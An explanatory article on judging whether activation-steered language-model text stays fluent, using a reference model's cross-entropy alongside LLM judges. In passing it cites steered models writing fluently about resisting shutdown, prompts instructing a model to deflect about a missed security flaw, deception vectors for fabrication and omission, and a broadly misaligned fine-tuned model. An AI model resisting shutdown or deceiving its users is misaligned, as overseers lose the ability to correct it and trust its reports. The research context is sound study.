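# Using a reference model's likelihood to judge whether steered text stays natural

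## Steered text and why its quality needs checking

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the model's internal state while it generates text. Researchers use it to shift topic, tone or attitude without retraining, for example to make a model more honest or less dismissive. It often damages the writing, so they have to check that the output still reads like ordinary prose. A common check is to have a second language model grade the output. Another is to feed the finished text to an unsteered model, called the reference model, and measure the probability it assigns to each token. Text that gets a much lower probability than the unsteered model's ordinary answers has probably drifted from how that model normally writes.

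### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with four candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for": "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of these and appends it to the text, then the model computes new probabilities for the next position. For a long answer, this step is repeated hundreds of times.

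Always picking the likeliest token (greedy decoding) gives text that Jurafsky and Martin describe as generic and often quite repetitive. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so in the toy example "the" would come up about a third of the time. But a real vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens, and together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing, using a setting called temperature. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

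Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, it can score text it did not write as easily as it can generate its own. Greedy decoding can make even an unsteered model repeat itself, so some repetition in a steered response may come from the decoding settings rather than the steering.

### What steering does to the text

A language model has dozens of layers between its input tokens and its output probabilities. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and steering changes these activations partway through the model. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest common method in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, where one response shows a behavior (say, welcoming correction by human overseers) and the other shows its opposite. They record the activations at one layer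 for both sets, then subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the behavior to get the steering vector. During generation, they multiply this vector by a coefficient, the steering strength, and add the result to the activations at that layer. A coefficient of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative one pushes it away from the behavior.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, show how text degrades as steering strength increases. They built steering vectors for simple topics such as yoga and added them to the activations of Gemma 2, a small open model, while it continued unrelated openings. At a moderate strength, the model continued a sentence about a favorite scientist by naming Deepak Chopra and then writing "I have been practicing yoga for 7 years". This is a strange answer about a scientist, but it is English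 and about yoga. At the highest strength they tested, a sentence about something the speaker did last year reached a beginner class and then repeated the word "initially" until the text stopped, without ever mentioning yoga. To compare strengths across methods, they divided the size of the change by the size of the original activations. This ratio was 0.6 for the scientist example and 1.3 for the repetitive one. The five other intervention methods they tried also led to repetition at high enough strengths.

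*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that adding a vector does not guarantee that the result stays within the range of activations the model has learned to turn into fluent text. The internal state drifts out of that range as the steering strength grows or as the effect builds up over many tokens. Each token also becomes input for the next, so an early error can spread.

The strength at which steering makes text break down is hard to predict. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes steering as highly sensitive to strength, with a single fixed coefficient often working poorly across varied inputs. In one model, Hundia and colleagues show a coefficient of 10 at layer 25 reducing a response about accepting correction to a repetitive loop, while the same coefficient at layer 21 gave a fluent response about resisting shutdown. Researchers therefore try many combinations of layer and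 coefficient and read the output.

A strong steering effect usually seems to come with damage of this kind. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. The intended effect and the side effects generally both rose as strength increased, and no activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for three steering methods. When steering did get a concept into the text, fluency fell steeply, partly because of repetition.

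### Three questions about a steered response

A verdict of "good" or "bad" on a steered response can run together three separate questions:

1. Did the intended change happen?

2. Does the text read naturally?

3. Does it answer the prompt?

A response can do well on some of these questions and badly on others, in almost any combination. The yoga response about the scientist is grammatical and on the steered topic but barely answers the prompt. An ordinary unsteered reply reads well and answers the prompt but doesn't show the intended change. When Bhalla and colleagues pushed a model toward religion, they also got a sentence that is grammatical and on the steered topic but makes no sense: "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?"

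*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose scoring scheme later studies have widely copied, turns the three questions into three grades. A language model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it works in the target concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which low grades pull down more than they would an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. When Wu and colleagues raised the steering strength, the instruction grade fell steadily for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept grade, which measures the intended effect, rose at first and then fell as well.

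Fluency usually means that wording and grammar read naturally, whatever the content. Coherence is broader and covers whether a response is fluent, holds together and fits its prompt. Bhalla and colleagues use roughly this broader sense. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as fluency, structure and grammaticality, which leaves out the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reproduces a grading prompt that scores coherence from 0 to 100 in the context of the question, but allows a completely incorrect answer to earn 100. Because these definitions differ, coherence scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

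### How a language model grades fluency

An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text according to written instructions. The fluency instructions that Hundia and colleagues adopted from Wu and colleagues tell the judge to ignore completeness, relevance and informativeness. The judge first describes any awkward phrasing, grammatical errors or repetitive structures, then rates the text from 0 to 2. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses a version with an added warning that a length limit may cut responses off mid-sentence, and an instruction not to mark them down for it. Without such a warning, a judge might penalize responses for being cut off and make the steering look worse than it was.

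A separate fluency grade is necessary because a grade for the intended behavior can miss even obvious damage. Hundia and colleagues asked a steered model whether it would agree to be changed to write in the style of a particular book. With a coefficient of 2, it agreed cheerfully and asked about the book. With a coefficient of 10, it began to agree and then repeated "What's gonna make it even better?" over and over. The judge gave the repetitive response +3 on a scale from −5 to 5 for willingness to accept correction, but the response's fluency grade was 0. The researchers therefore kept only combinations of layer and strength for which nearly all of the 32 responses scored at least 1 for fluency.

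To check their judge's fluency grades, Macocco and colleagues graded about 1,200 responses by hand on the same 0–2 scale as the judge, a model with 32 billion parameters. The two fluency grades matched exactly in 1,004 cases and differed by the full two points in only 15. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports much weaker agreement, with a rank correlation between people and judge of 0.194 for fluency, against 0.548 for the presence of the concept. Human grades there were also 0.33 points higher than the judge's on average. The fluency correlation is low partly because 77% of the human fluency ratings were at the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with. Still, the two results together suggest that judges are better at telling broken text from sound text than at ranking responses that are all acceptable.

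A judge model can fail to catch even badly broken text. Bhalla and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as their judge, and it gave a coherence score of 5 to both the yoga response about the scientist and the "initially" loop. Across 100 responses from the same steered model, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those of human raters, so a judge can do well on average and still miss a failure that any human reader would notice.

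### Why researchers want a second signal

One reason is that reliable judge scores are expensive. Macocco and colleagues found scores reliable only when they came from very large models, and steering experiments need a lot of scores. Hundia and colleagues searched 22 layers and five strengths, with 32 responses for each combination. That is 3,520 responses for one behavior in one model, and each needs one grade for behavior and another for fluency. They studied five behaviors in three models with three ways of building the vector, so a full search takes more than 300,000 grades. They used a small, cheap judge, and much of their paper is about how to avoid searching every layer.

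Judges also have known biases. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that scores depend on a response's length and, when a judge compares several responses, on its position. It also reviews evidence that judges favor text from models of their own family, which is a problem for steering research because the steered model and the judge may well come from the same family. Other findings in the review are that judges often substitute their own interpretation for the written criteria, and that they confuse fluency with relevance, which a steering study needs to tell apart. Judges differ in strictness as well. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, the severity of twelve judges spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A rule such as "keep responses that score at least 1" could therefore let through quite different text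 depending on the judge.

Relying on one judge for every score is also risky. Herbster and colleagues steered models toward honesty and compassion, and had the same judge score both the trait and the coherence of each response. They then chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score among settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. If a warm, compassionate tone also raised the coherence score, which psychologists call a halo effect, the coherence requirement would be loosest where steering was strongest.

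It is unclear how large the halo effect is in practice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion at a time to guard against it, and Herbster and colleagues likewise asked for their two scores separately. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a first comparison suggested that the effect was at least as strong in LLM judges as in trained human graders, but a closer check on matched material found no credible excess. That study used essays, and the result may differ for heavily steered text. Even if the halo effect is weak, using one model for both scores is risky because its mistakes can enter both, and nothing else in the experiment would catch them. Hundia and colleagues list their reliance on one judge as a limitation, although they were satisfied with it after reading its scores themselves.

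Herbster and colleagues used outside checks, including the probability that the unsteered model assigned to each steered response. Computing this probability takes one pass through a model that the researchers already have running. It requires no grading instructions and no ratings of honesty or compassion that could influence the quality score. The measure has weaknesses, including its failure to penalize loops. After eight repetitions of "initially", a language model will assign a high probability to a ninth.

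## How the score is computed

The score is called the reference cross-entropy. To compute it, a model writes a response with the intervention on, and then the same model scores that response with the intervention off.

### From finished text to token probabilities

The first run is the same as in any steering experiment. Herbster and colleagues had their models generate up to 1,024 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. They used top-p sampling at 0.9, which draws each token from only the most likely ones that together hold 90% of the probability. A hook, a small piece of code that runs whenever the model reaches a certain layer, changed the activations.

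Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the hook restores the original model. If the hook stayed on by mistake, the steered model would be scoring its own text and would probably assign a high likelihood to most of it, however strange it was. The second run also has to process the prompt from scratch. Herbster and colleagues found that steering had a stronger effect when it was applied to the prompt as well as the response, and in that case any prompt activations reused from the first run would still contain the change.

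The unsteered model then receives the prompt followed by the finished response. At each position it computes probabilities for the next token, and researchers look up the probability of the token that actually comes next instead of sampling one. If the response contains "I have been practicing yoga", they record the probability the model assigns to "yoga" after "I have been practicing", even if it assigns "law" a much higher probability. This is usually called teacher forcing. Because the whole text already exists, the model can process all positions in one pass, whereas generating the response took one pass per token. The prompt serves only as context, and its tokens do not count toward the score.

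### The formula and a four-token example

Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response. This product shrinks with almost every token, so a long response would nearly always look worse than a short one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens gives an average. Herbster and colleagues define the score as

H = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, s⁺, q)

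Here T is the number of scored tokens, yₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all T positions. The terms after the vertical bar are the model's input at that point, which consists of the earlier tokens of the response, the user's question q, and a system prompt s⁺. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chat model receives before the conversation. The logarithm is natural, so H is measured in nats. A lower H means that the reference model assigns the text a higher probability.

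Suppose the reference model gives the four tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which add up to about 4.6. Dividing by four gives a cross-entropy of 1.15 nats. The perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.16, so the model's average uncertainty was about the same as for a choice among three equally likely tokens.

The last token accounts for half of the total. If its probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the cross-entropy would double to 2.30 and the perplexity would rise to 10, even with the other three tokens unchanged. In a response of 50 tokens, the same change to one token would raise the cross-entropy by only 0.09 nats. One odd word therefore has little effect on the average in a text of ordinary length, but frequent odd words raise it a lot.

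Perplexity and cross-entropy carry the same information for a single response, but their averages over many responses can differ. Two responses with cross-entropies of 1 and 3 have perplexities of 2.7 and 20.1. The mean perplexity is 11.4, while the mean cross-entropy of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4. Mean perplexity therefore gives more weight to a few badly broken responses. Herbster and colleagues report cross-entropy because they find it scales more interpretably with steering strength.

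### The matched baseline

A cross-entropy of 1.15 means little by itself. Even text that the reference model wrote scores above zero, because there are usually several reasonable next tokens and each has a probability below one. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the result that, in a long response sampled from a model, the average negative log-probability per token is close to the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, so a model's score on its own ordinary writing reflects how many reasonable options it usually has for the next token.

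Some models spread their probability over many more next tokens than others. Yang, Li and Holtzman measure this spread as an effective number of next tokens, which is on the same scale as perplexity. At the start of a response, they found values as far apart as 12 for a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and 1.2 for a version further trained to follow instructions. At those positions, a perplexity of 3 would be low for the base model but high for the instruction-trained version.

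Herbster and colleagues therefore compute the same quantity on the unsteered model's own response to the same question. If the unsteered responses average 0.75 nats and the steered ones 1.15, the difference is 0.40 nats, or a perplexity about 1.5 times as high. Using the same questions matters because some, such as a request for a story, allow many more sensible responses than others, such as a request for the capital of France.

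The difference in perplexity between steered and unsteered text can be small. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered a small Llama model to emphasize values such as social equity when it answered questions about climate. They then turned steering off and scored the responses with the same model. On 50 questions, mean perplexity rose from 2.27 without steering to 2.48 with ordinary steering (9%) and 2.60 with a corrected method that keeps the steering from affecting other values (15%). Fluency grades from an LLM judge also fell only slightly, from 4.16 on a five-point scale to 3.98 and 4.00, respectively. Pan and colleagues note that a model's perplexity on its own output is a relative measure, so the 2.60 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the unsteered 2.27.

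### Settings that change the result

The score depends heavily on the context that the reference model reads. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty test, the system prompt tells the model that it has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asks about it. The prompt ends with an instruction either to deflect (the malicious version) or to report truthfully (the aligned version). The steered model responds under the malicious prompt, because the experiment tests whether steering can restore honesty, while the reference model reads the same response under the aligned prompt.

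If the reference model also read the malicious prompt, successful steering could look like damage. A frank admission is unlikely after an instruction to deflect, so it would score poorly however well it was written. Under the aligned prompt, which contains an instruction to be truthful, an admission is likely but a fluent lie is not, so the score does not measure fluency alone. In one of the two models that Herbster and colleagues tested, unsteered dishonest answers had nearly the same coherence grade as honest ones (94 against 95) but considerably higher cross-entropy.

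Pan and colleagues gave the reference model no context, only the text of the response. One of their example questions is whether to invest in nuclear energy to combat climate change. A model given this question will assign a higher probability to the word "nuclear" early in the answer than a model given only the answer. Leaving out the question also means that the score does not measure whether the response answers it, so a fluent response to a different question would score just as well.

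Missing context can also make an ordinary change of emphasis look like damage from steering. In a comparison on 100 questions, Pan and colleagues found that asking the model to emphasize a value, without steering, raised median perplexity from 2.19 to 2.32, while their corrected steering method raised it to 2.48. The reference model was not given the request for emphasis, so its scores could not account for it. The increase from prompting alone was almost half as large as the increase from steering, so part of the steering increase may come from what the responses are about rather than from worse writing.

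A related choice is whether to include the chat template, the special markers that show a chat model where each turn begins and ends. Herbster and colleagues' formula includes a system prompt and a question, which a chat model normally receives inside such a template, while Pan and colleagues left the template out. Without it, an instruction-tuned model has fewer signs that the text is an assistant's reply rather than, say, part of a web page. Such signs can strongly affect a model's predictions. When Yang, Li and Holtzman gave a base model a short opening in the style of an instruction-tuned one, its range of likely tokens narrowed quickly. Either choice can work if it is applied to both steered and unsteered responses, but scores computed with a template are not comparable to scores computed without one.

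Scoring more tokens tends to lower the average because a model's writing usually becomes more predictable as it goes on. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured predictability at every fifth token and found that the effective number of choices declined over the response in most tasks. If the first 50 tokens of every response average 1.2 nats and all later ones average 0.6, a 100-token response scores 0.90 and a 600-token response scores 0.65, although neither is better written.

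Steering often changes response length, so the effect of length can be mistaken for an effect on quality. In Herbster and colleagues' compassion experiments, strong steering with a fixed vector lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 in one model. In the other model, steered responses were far shorter than unsteered ones. The researchers therefore scored only the first 50 tokens of each response. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that the variation between sampled responses shrank rapidly within the first ten tokens, so an average over 50 tokens is less noisy than it might seem.

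The score ignores everything after the first 50 tokens, which are only two or three sentences, or 5% of a 1,000-token response. A response that starts well but gets stuck repeating itself at token 200 would be scored only on its good opening. One remedy is to score successive blocks of 50 tokens and compare each with the same block of the unsteered responses. This keeps the compared texts the same length and shows where the steered text starts to go wrong.

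Sampling temperature also affects the score, because a lower temperature makes the generating model pick likely tokens more often. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example with four candidate words, the same model averages 1.21 nats per token at a temperature of 1, 1.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.82 when it always picks the most likely word. If researchers sampled the steered responses at a low temperature and the baseline at a high one, the difference in temperature could easily hide damage from steering.

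The second run should use neither temperature scaling nor top-p sampling. Top-p sampling sets the probability of every token outside the most likely group to zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. A steered response is quite likely to contain at least one such token, which would make the whole score infinite. With the full probabilities, an unusual token gets a large but finite penalty.

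### Running the steered model on human text

Macocco and colleagues describe perplexity as a common "guardrail" in steering studies, a check for general damage. But papers use "perplexity" for two different tests. In the test described so far, the unsteered model scores text that the steered model wrote. In the other, the steered model scores text written by people, with the intervention still on. This second test measures how much worse the model has become at predicting ordinary text. It doesn't directly measure anything about the model's own responses, because the model doesn't write any.

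The second test doesn't require generating responses, and since the text is the same for every steering strength, differences in length or topic cannot affect the comparison. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) ran steered models on 128 high-quality samples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human ratings. They used the relative increase in perplexity as a proxy for lost fluency, and divided the steering effect by it to get a single score for comparing methods. This assumes that a steered model writes badly if it predicts human text badly.

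Figures in Luikham (2026), *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, cast doubt on this assumption. Luikham steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors for two kinds of deception, fabrication (making up facts) and omission (leaving them out). Some vectors came from cases where the model was instructed to deceive, and others from cases where the scenario only gave it a reason to. Luikham measured the steered model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had an LLM judge grade the coherence of the model's answers from 0 to 100. The table below gives some of the results, with coherence grades for the scenarios that contain no instruction to deceive. "Response" and "prompt" refer to the tokens whose activations Luikham used to build the vector.

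| Steering vector | Strength | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Coherence of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.81 | 100 |
| Instructed fabrication, response | −0.5 | 7.99 | 100 |
| Instructed fabrication, response | −1 | 48.17 | 100 |
| Instructed fabrication, response | −1.5 | 276 | 93 |
| Spontaneous fabrication, prompt | +1.5 | 15.22 | 68 |
| Spontaneous omission, response | +1.5 | 11,146 | 76 |

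The instructed fabrication vector raises perplexity from 7.99 to 276 as its strength grows. At a strength of −1, perplexity is ten times its normal value, but the judge gave the answers full marks for coherence. With the spontaneous fabrication vector, perplexity is only 15, but the answers are much less coherent. Someone choosing between the fourth and fifth rows by perplexity on Wikipedia would pick the setting with the worse writing.

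The judge that assigned the coherence grades was too lenient on damaged text. Luikham also graded 120 responses by hand, and the two rankings agreed well (a correlation of 0.84), but the responses that the judge graded below 90 averaged 50 from the judge and 24 by hand. The answers graded 68 and 76 may therefore be worse than they look. This leniency does not explain the mismatch, because it would tend to make the fifth row look better than it is.

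Perplexity on human text detects a real change in the model. Random vectors at strength −1.5 raised it only to between 5.67 and 5.85, so the increase to 276 depends on the vector's direction and not just its size. The increase also roughly fits the assumption by von Rütte and colleagues that log perplexity grows with the square of steering strength. Under that assumption, the increases in log perplexity at strengths 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would have a ratio of 1:4:9. For the instructed fabrication vector, they are 0.51, 2.30 and 4.05 nats, a ratio of about 1:4.5:8.

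The two measures can disagree because they are computed on different tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia depends on the probability the steered model assigns to tokens that human writers chose, in articles that look nothing like a chat. When the steered model answers a question, it samples tokens from its own probabilities, and the resulting sentences can be fluent even if the model predicts the next word of an encyclopedia article poorly.

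Perplexity on human text also reflects both damage and the intended effect of steering. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered a small Gemma model with a feature related to French and ran it on a random sample of texts from the Pile, a large training collection. The text whose probability rose most was in French, and the one whose probability fell most was in Dutch. A vector that works as intended can therefore raise or lower perplexity, depending on the texts tested.

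Hao and colleagues argue that text of this kind is a poor test for instruction-tuned models, whose normal output looks different. For those models they used a third arrangement, in which the unsteered model answers a set of questions and the steered model scores the answers. Even at a low steering strength, perplexity rose on almost all topics. Like the reference cross-entropy, this test compares the steered and unsteered models on text that one of them wrote, but it is sensitive to different failures. If a steered model gives its normal answer half the time and nonsense the other half, each normal answer is half as probable as before. Over 100 tokens, that adds only 0.007 nats per token, so the steered model's score for the unsteered answers would barely change. If the unsteered model scored the steered model's responses instead, about half of them would have a very high cross-entropy.

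## Which model should serve as the reference

Any language model with accessible token probabilities can score a finished response, but what the score means depends on the model. A score from the model that wrote the response, with steering turned off, measures how likely that model was to write it unsteered, while a score from a different model measures how typical the response is of that model's training text.

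### The original model without steering

Herbster and colleagues use the original model, which fits their aim of restoring the behavior it shows under an aligned system prompt.

The drawback is that the score rises whenever the text differs from what the original model usually writes, even if the researchers wanted that difference. Suppose they steer a chat model from long, cautious answers toward short, blunt ones. A well-written blunt answer will have a high cross-entropy only because the original model rarely writes that way.

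Something similar may have happened in the quality check by Pan and colleagues, who also used the original model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, as the reference. Their corrected method increases the steering coefficients, especially when the vectors for different values point in similar directions. They therefore checked quality on the set of vectors that overlapped most, where damage was most likely. GPT-4o graded the fluency of each of the 50 responses per method once, under instructions to ignore content. The corrected method did worse than ordinary steering on mean perplexity (2.60 against 2.48) but slightly better on fluency (4.00 against 3.98).

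The fluency difference is too small to mean anything. Over 50 responses, averages of 3.98 and 4.00 differ by one point in total, so a single response graded one point higher would account for it. The perplexity difference seems more reliable, since it also appears in the medians (2.36 and 2.55). One possible explanation is that the corrected method was better at emphasizing the requested value without also emphasizing others, and its responses may have moved further from what the original model would have written. The judge had instructions to ignore that kind of change.

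Pan and colleagues' larger comparison, on 100 questions, supports this explanation only in part. Combining the corrected steering with a written request for emphasis made the intended effect nearly three times as strong and raised median perplexity from 2.48 to 2.79, but fluency hardly changed (3.97 and 4.01). However, the written request alone had a stronger effect than steering alone, with a perplexity of only 2.32. Even that figure may be too high, because they sampled the prompted responses at temperature 0.7 but used greedy decoding for the steered and unsteered ones. Steering therefore seems to raise perplexity by more than the change in content explains, although the judge's scores barely reflect this.

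### A separate model

Macocco and colleagues scored every response with OLMo2-13B, a model they did not steer. They explain that they did not know how an intervention changes a model's own output probabilities, which was part of what they were studying. This is a good reason not to score responses with a model while it is being steered, but it doesn't rule out using the same model with steering turned off, since its probabilities then return to normal.

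The breadth of the study is a better argument for their choice of an outside scorer. They compared four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, under prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods. Scoring each response with the original model would have required eight scorers, whereas one outside scorer puts all the responses on the same scale.

Bhalla and colleagues also steered several models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, and scored their output with Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted a scorer stronger than the models they steered, and chose this one for its performance, reasonable size and open weights. A weak model such as GPT-2 small may assign a low probability to a sentence only because it models the subject poorly. A stronger scorer is less likely to do this. For Llama 3 8B, however, the scorer was only a later release of the same size. Both research teams found that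 an outside scorer could still give repetitive text a low perplexity.

An outside scorer may still share blind spots with the LLM judge if both come from the same model family, because models in a family learn from similar data. Bhalla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both to compute perplexity and to grade coherence, and Macocco and colleagues used a larger OLMo2 model as the judge. Herbster and colleagues scored text with the original Llama and Qwen models but used a judge from OpenAI, so their two measures are less likely to fail in the same way.

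The size of the scorer matters as well. In a test described in *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025), four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters scored the same worked solutions to math problems. Average perplexity ranged from 1.4 to 2.0. The paper considers this range narrow, but it is wide for a steering study. The highest average is 43% above the lowest, while Pan and colleagues' corrected steering raised mean perplexity by only 15%. If researchers scored steered text with one model and the baseline with another, the change of scorer could easily shift perplexity more than the steering did.

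The reference can also be either a base model or an instruction-tuned one. An instruction-tuned model concentrates its probability on wording typical of an AI assistant, while a base model spreads it over many kinds of text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the base version of Llama 3 8B as a consistent baseline for comparing language models with human authors. An instruction-tuned model would probably have assigned higher likelihood to the machine-written texts because of their assistant-like style.

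A base model is the better reference when steering is supposed to move a chat model away from its usual style, for instance toward a diary entry or casual speech. If the response should still sound like an assistant, an instruction-tuned model will be more sensitive to departures from that style. Base models are also trained on a lot of careless writing from the web, so they may penalize sloppy prose less.

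### Why models assign high probabilities to their own text

In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured self-perplexity, their term for a model's perplexity on its own text. They used GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, and an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. For each of four collections, each model wrote 1,000 texts from short descriptions of human texts, then scored its own texts and the human ones. The table below gives the perplexities.

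| Collection | GPT-2, human text | GPT-2, own text | Llama 3, human text | Llama 3, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 47.15 | 21.76 | 28.02 | 2.93 |
| News articles | 23.14 | 23.95 | 12.84 | 8.21 |
| Wikipedia | 26.10 | 21.67 | 9.71 | 2.56 |
| Scientific abstracts | 44.09 | 24.11 | 20.11 | 2.98 |
| Average | 35.12 | 22.87 | 17.67 | 4.17 |

A model's perplexity on its own text reflects only its own unpredictability. Human writers also make choices that differ from the model's predictions, which raises its perplexity on their text. On average, Llama's perplexity was 4.2 times as high on human text as on its own, compared with 1.5 times for GPT-2. Instruction-tuned models are unusually predictable, which may be why the gap is so much larger for Llama. The two models also differ in size, so training may not be the only reason.

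A model's own text does not always score better than human text. GPT-2 assigned slightly lower perplexity to human news articles than to its own, perhaps because news writing follows fixed conventions and is easy to predict. Llama's gap between human text and its own was also smallest for news. Chang and colleagues point out that the prompts for news articles contained a lot of human writing, which probably made Llama's articles more like the human ones. When Llama edited human texts instead of writing new ones, its average perplexity was 7.99, between its averages for new texts and for human text.

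Chang and colleagues also put a hidden mark in the models' output by making a random half of the vocabulary more likely during generation. Perplexity on new texts rose from 22.87 to 31.37 for GPT-2 and from 4.17 to 5.20 for Llama, increases of 37% and 25%. But both values are below the perplexity of human text, so with human text as the baseline, the marked output would have looked better than normal. Only a comparison with the same model's unmarked output shows the increase in perplexity.

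Human text is a poor baseline for a separate scorer too, because machine-written text generally gets lower perplexity even from a model that didn't write it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2 to score personal narratives before and after three newer models rewrote them. Average perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 when GPT-5.4 did the rewriting, to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), which compares tools for detecting AI-written text, uses this difference in perplexity under GPT-2 and similar models to identify such text. Unsteered responses to the same prompts are therefore a better baseline than human writing, whichever model does the scoring.

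### Comparing scores across tokenizers

Perplexities from two reference models are usually not comparable, because the models' tokenizers may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign a sentence the same total probability, which corresponds to a negative log-likelihood of 24 nats. The first model's tokenizer splits the sentence into 10 tokens, so the cross-entropy is 2.4 nats per token and the perplexity is 11.0. The second splits it into 12 tokens, which gives 2.0 nats per token and a perplexity of 7.4. The second model's perplexity is lower only because the same total is divided by more tokens.

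The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text itself, in characters or in bytes. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and a plain English letter takes up one, so the two are nearly the same for English. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

bits per byte = (T / B) × H / ln 2

where T is the number of tokens, B the number of bytes and H the cross-entropy in nats per token. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. For both models in the example, the result is 0.69 bits per byte.

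*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that the Llama 3.2 tokenizer covers about 4.73 bytes of English web text per token. Pan and colleagues' scorer uses the same tokenizer, so their mean perplexities of 2.27 without steering and 2.60 with the corrected method correspond to roughly 0.25 and 0.29 bits per byte. Counting the tokens and bytes of each response is more accurate, since steering can change the ratio. For example, a misspelled or invented word usually splits into more tokens than an ordinary word of the same length. *zip2zip* (2025) uses a related measure, byte-level perplexity, on which the same two values would be about 1.19 and 1.22.

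Bits per byte does not completely remove the tokenizer's influence. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that assign every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits because there are more alternatives, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, the score was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The gap between trained models may be far smaller, but even a twentieth of 0.88 would be about as large as the 0.04 bits per byte between Pan and colleagues' corrected steering and their baseline.

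A lower bits-per-byte score does not identify a better reference model either. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined versions of one network that another researcher had trained with 85 different tokenizers. The versions' bits per byte on grammatical sentences had a correlation of only 0.02 with their results on a grammar test built from the same sentences.

Steering studies can avoid most of these problems by using the same scorer throughout. The score depends on the scorer's tokenizer, not on the tokenizer of the model that wrote the text. Macocco and colleagues scored responses from different models with OLMo2-13B, which split all of them with its own tokenizer, so the scores are on one scale. Herbster and colleagues' scores for Llama and Qwen are on different scales, so each set has to be compared with its own baseline.

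Researchers can also put different scorers on a common scale. *Ask a Local* (2025), which looks for made-up claims in answers, notes that perplexities differ between models because of their design and training data. It rescales each model's perplexities so that those for the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies the same rescaling to the answer. A steering study could base the rescaling on its unsteered responses. If these average 0.75 nats with a standard deviation of 0.10, a steered response at 1.15 nats is four standard deviations above the mean, and researchers can compare that figure with another scorer's.

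### When to report two references

Two reference models are useful when the intended change, such as a new style or persona, would make a response unusual for the original model. If cross-entropy is well above the baseline under the original model but not under a separate one, the response is probably ordinary writing of a kind that the original model rarely produces. If it is well above the baseline under both, steering is more likely to have damaged the text, although an obscure topic could have the same effect. The original model is usually enough for comparing several strengths of one vector in one model when the style should stay the same.

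A second reference also helps when the original model is a poor standard. Herbster and colleagues steered one model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Without steering, that model still has the behavior they wanted to remove, so it could assign a low likelihood to a good response. The version from before the fine-tuning would be a more suitable reference, and reporting the text's likelihood under both models would show whether steering had brought it closer to what the earlier version would write.

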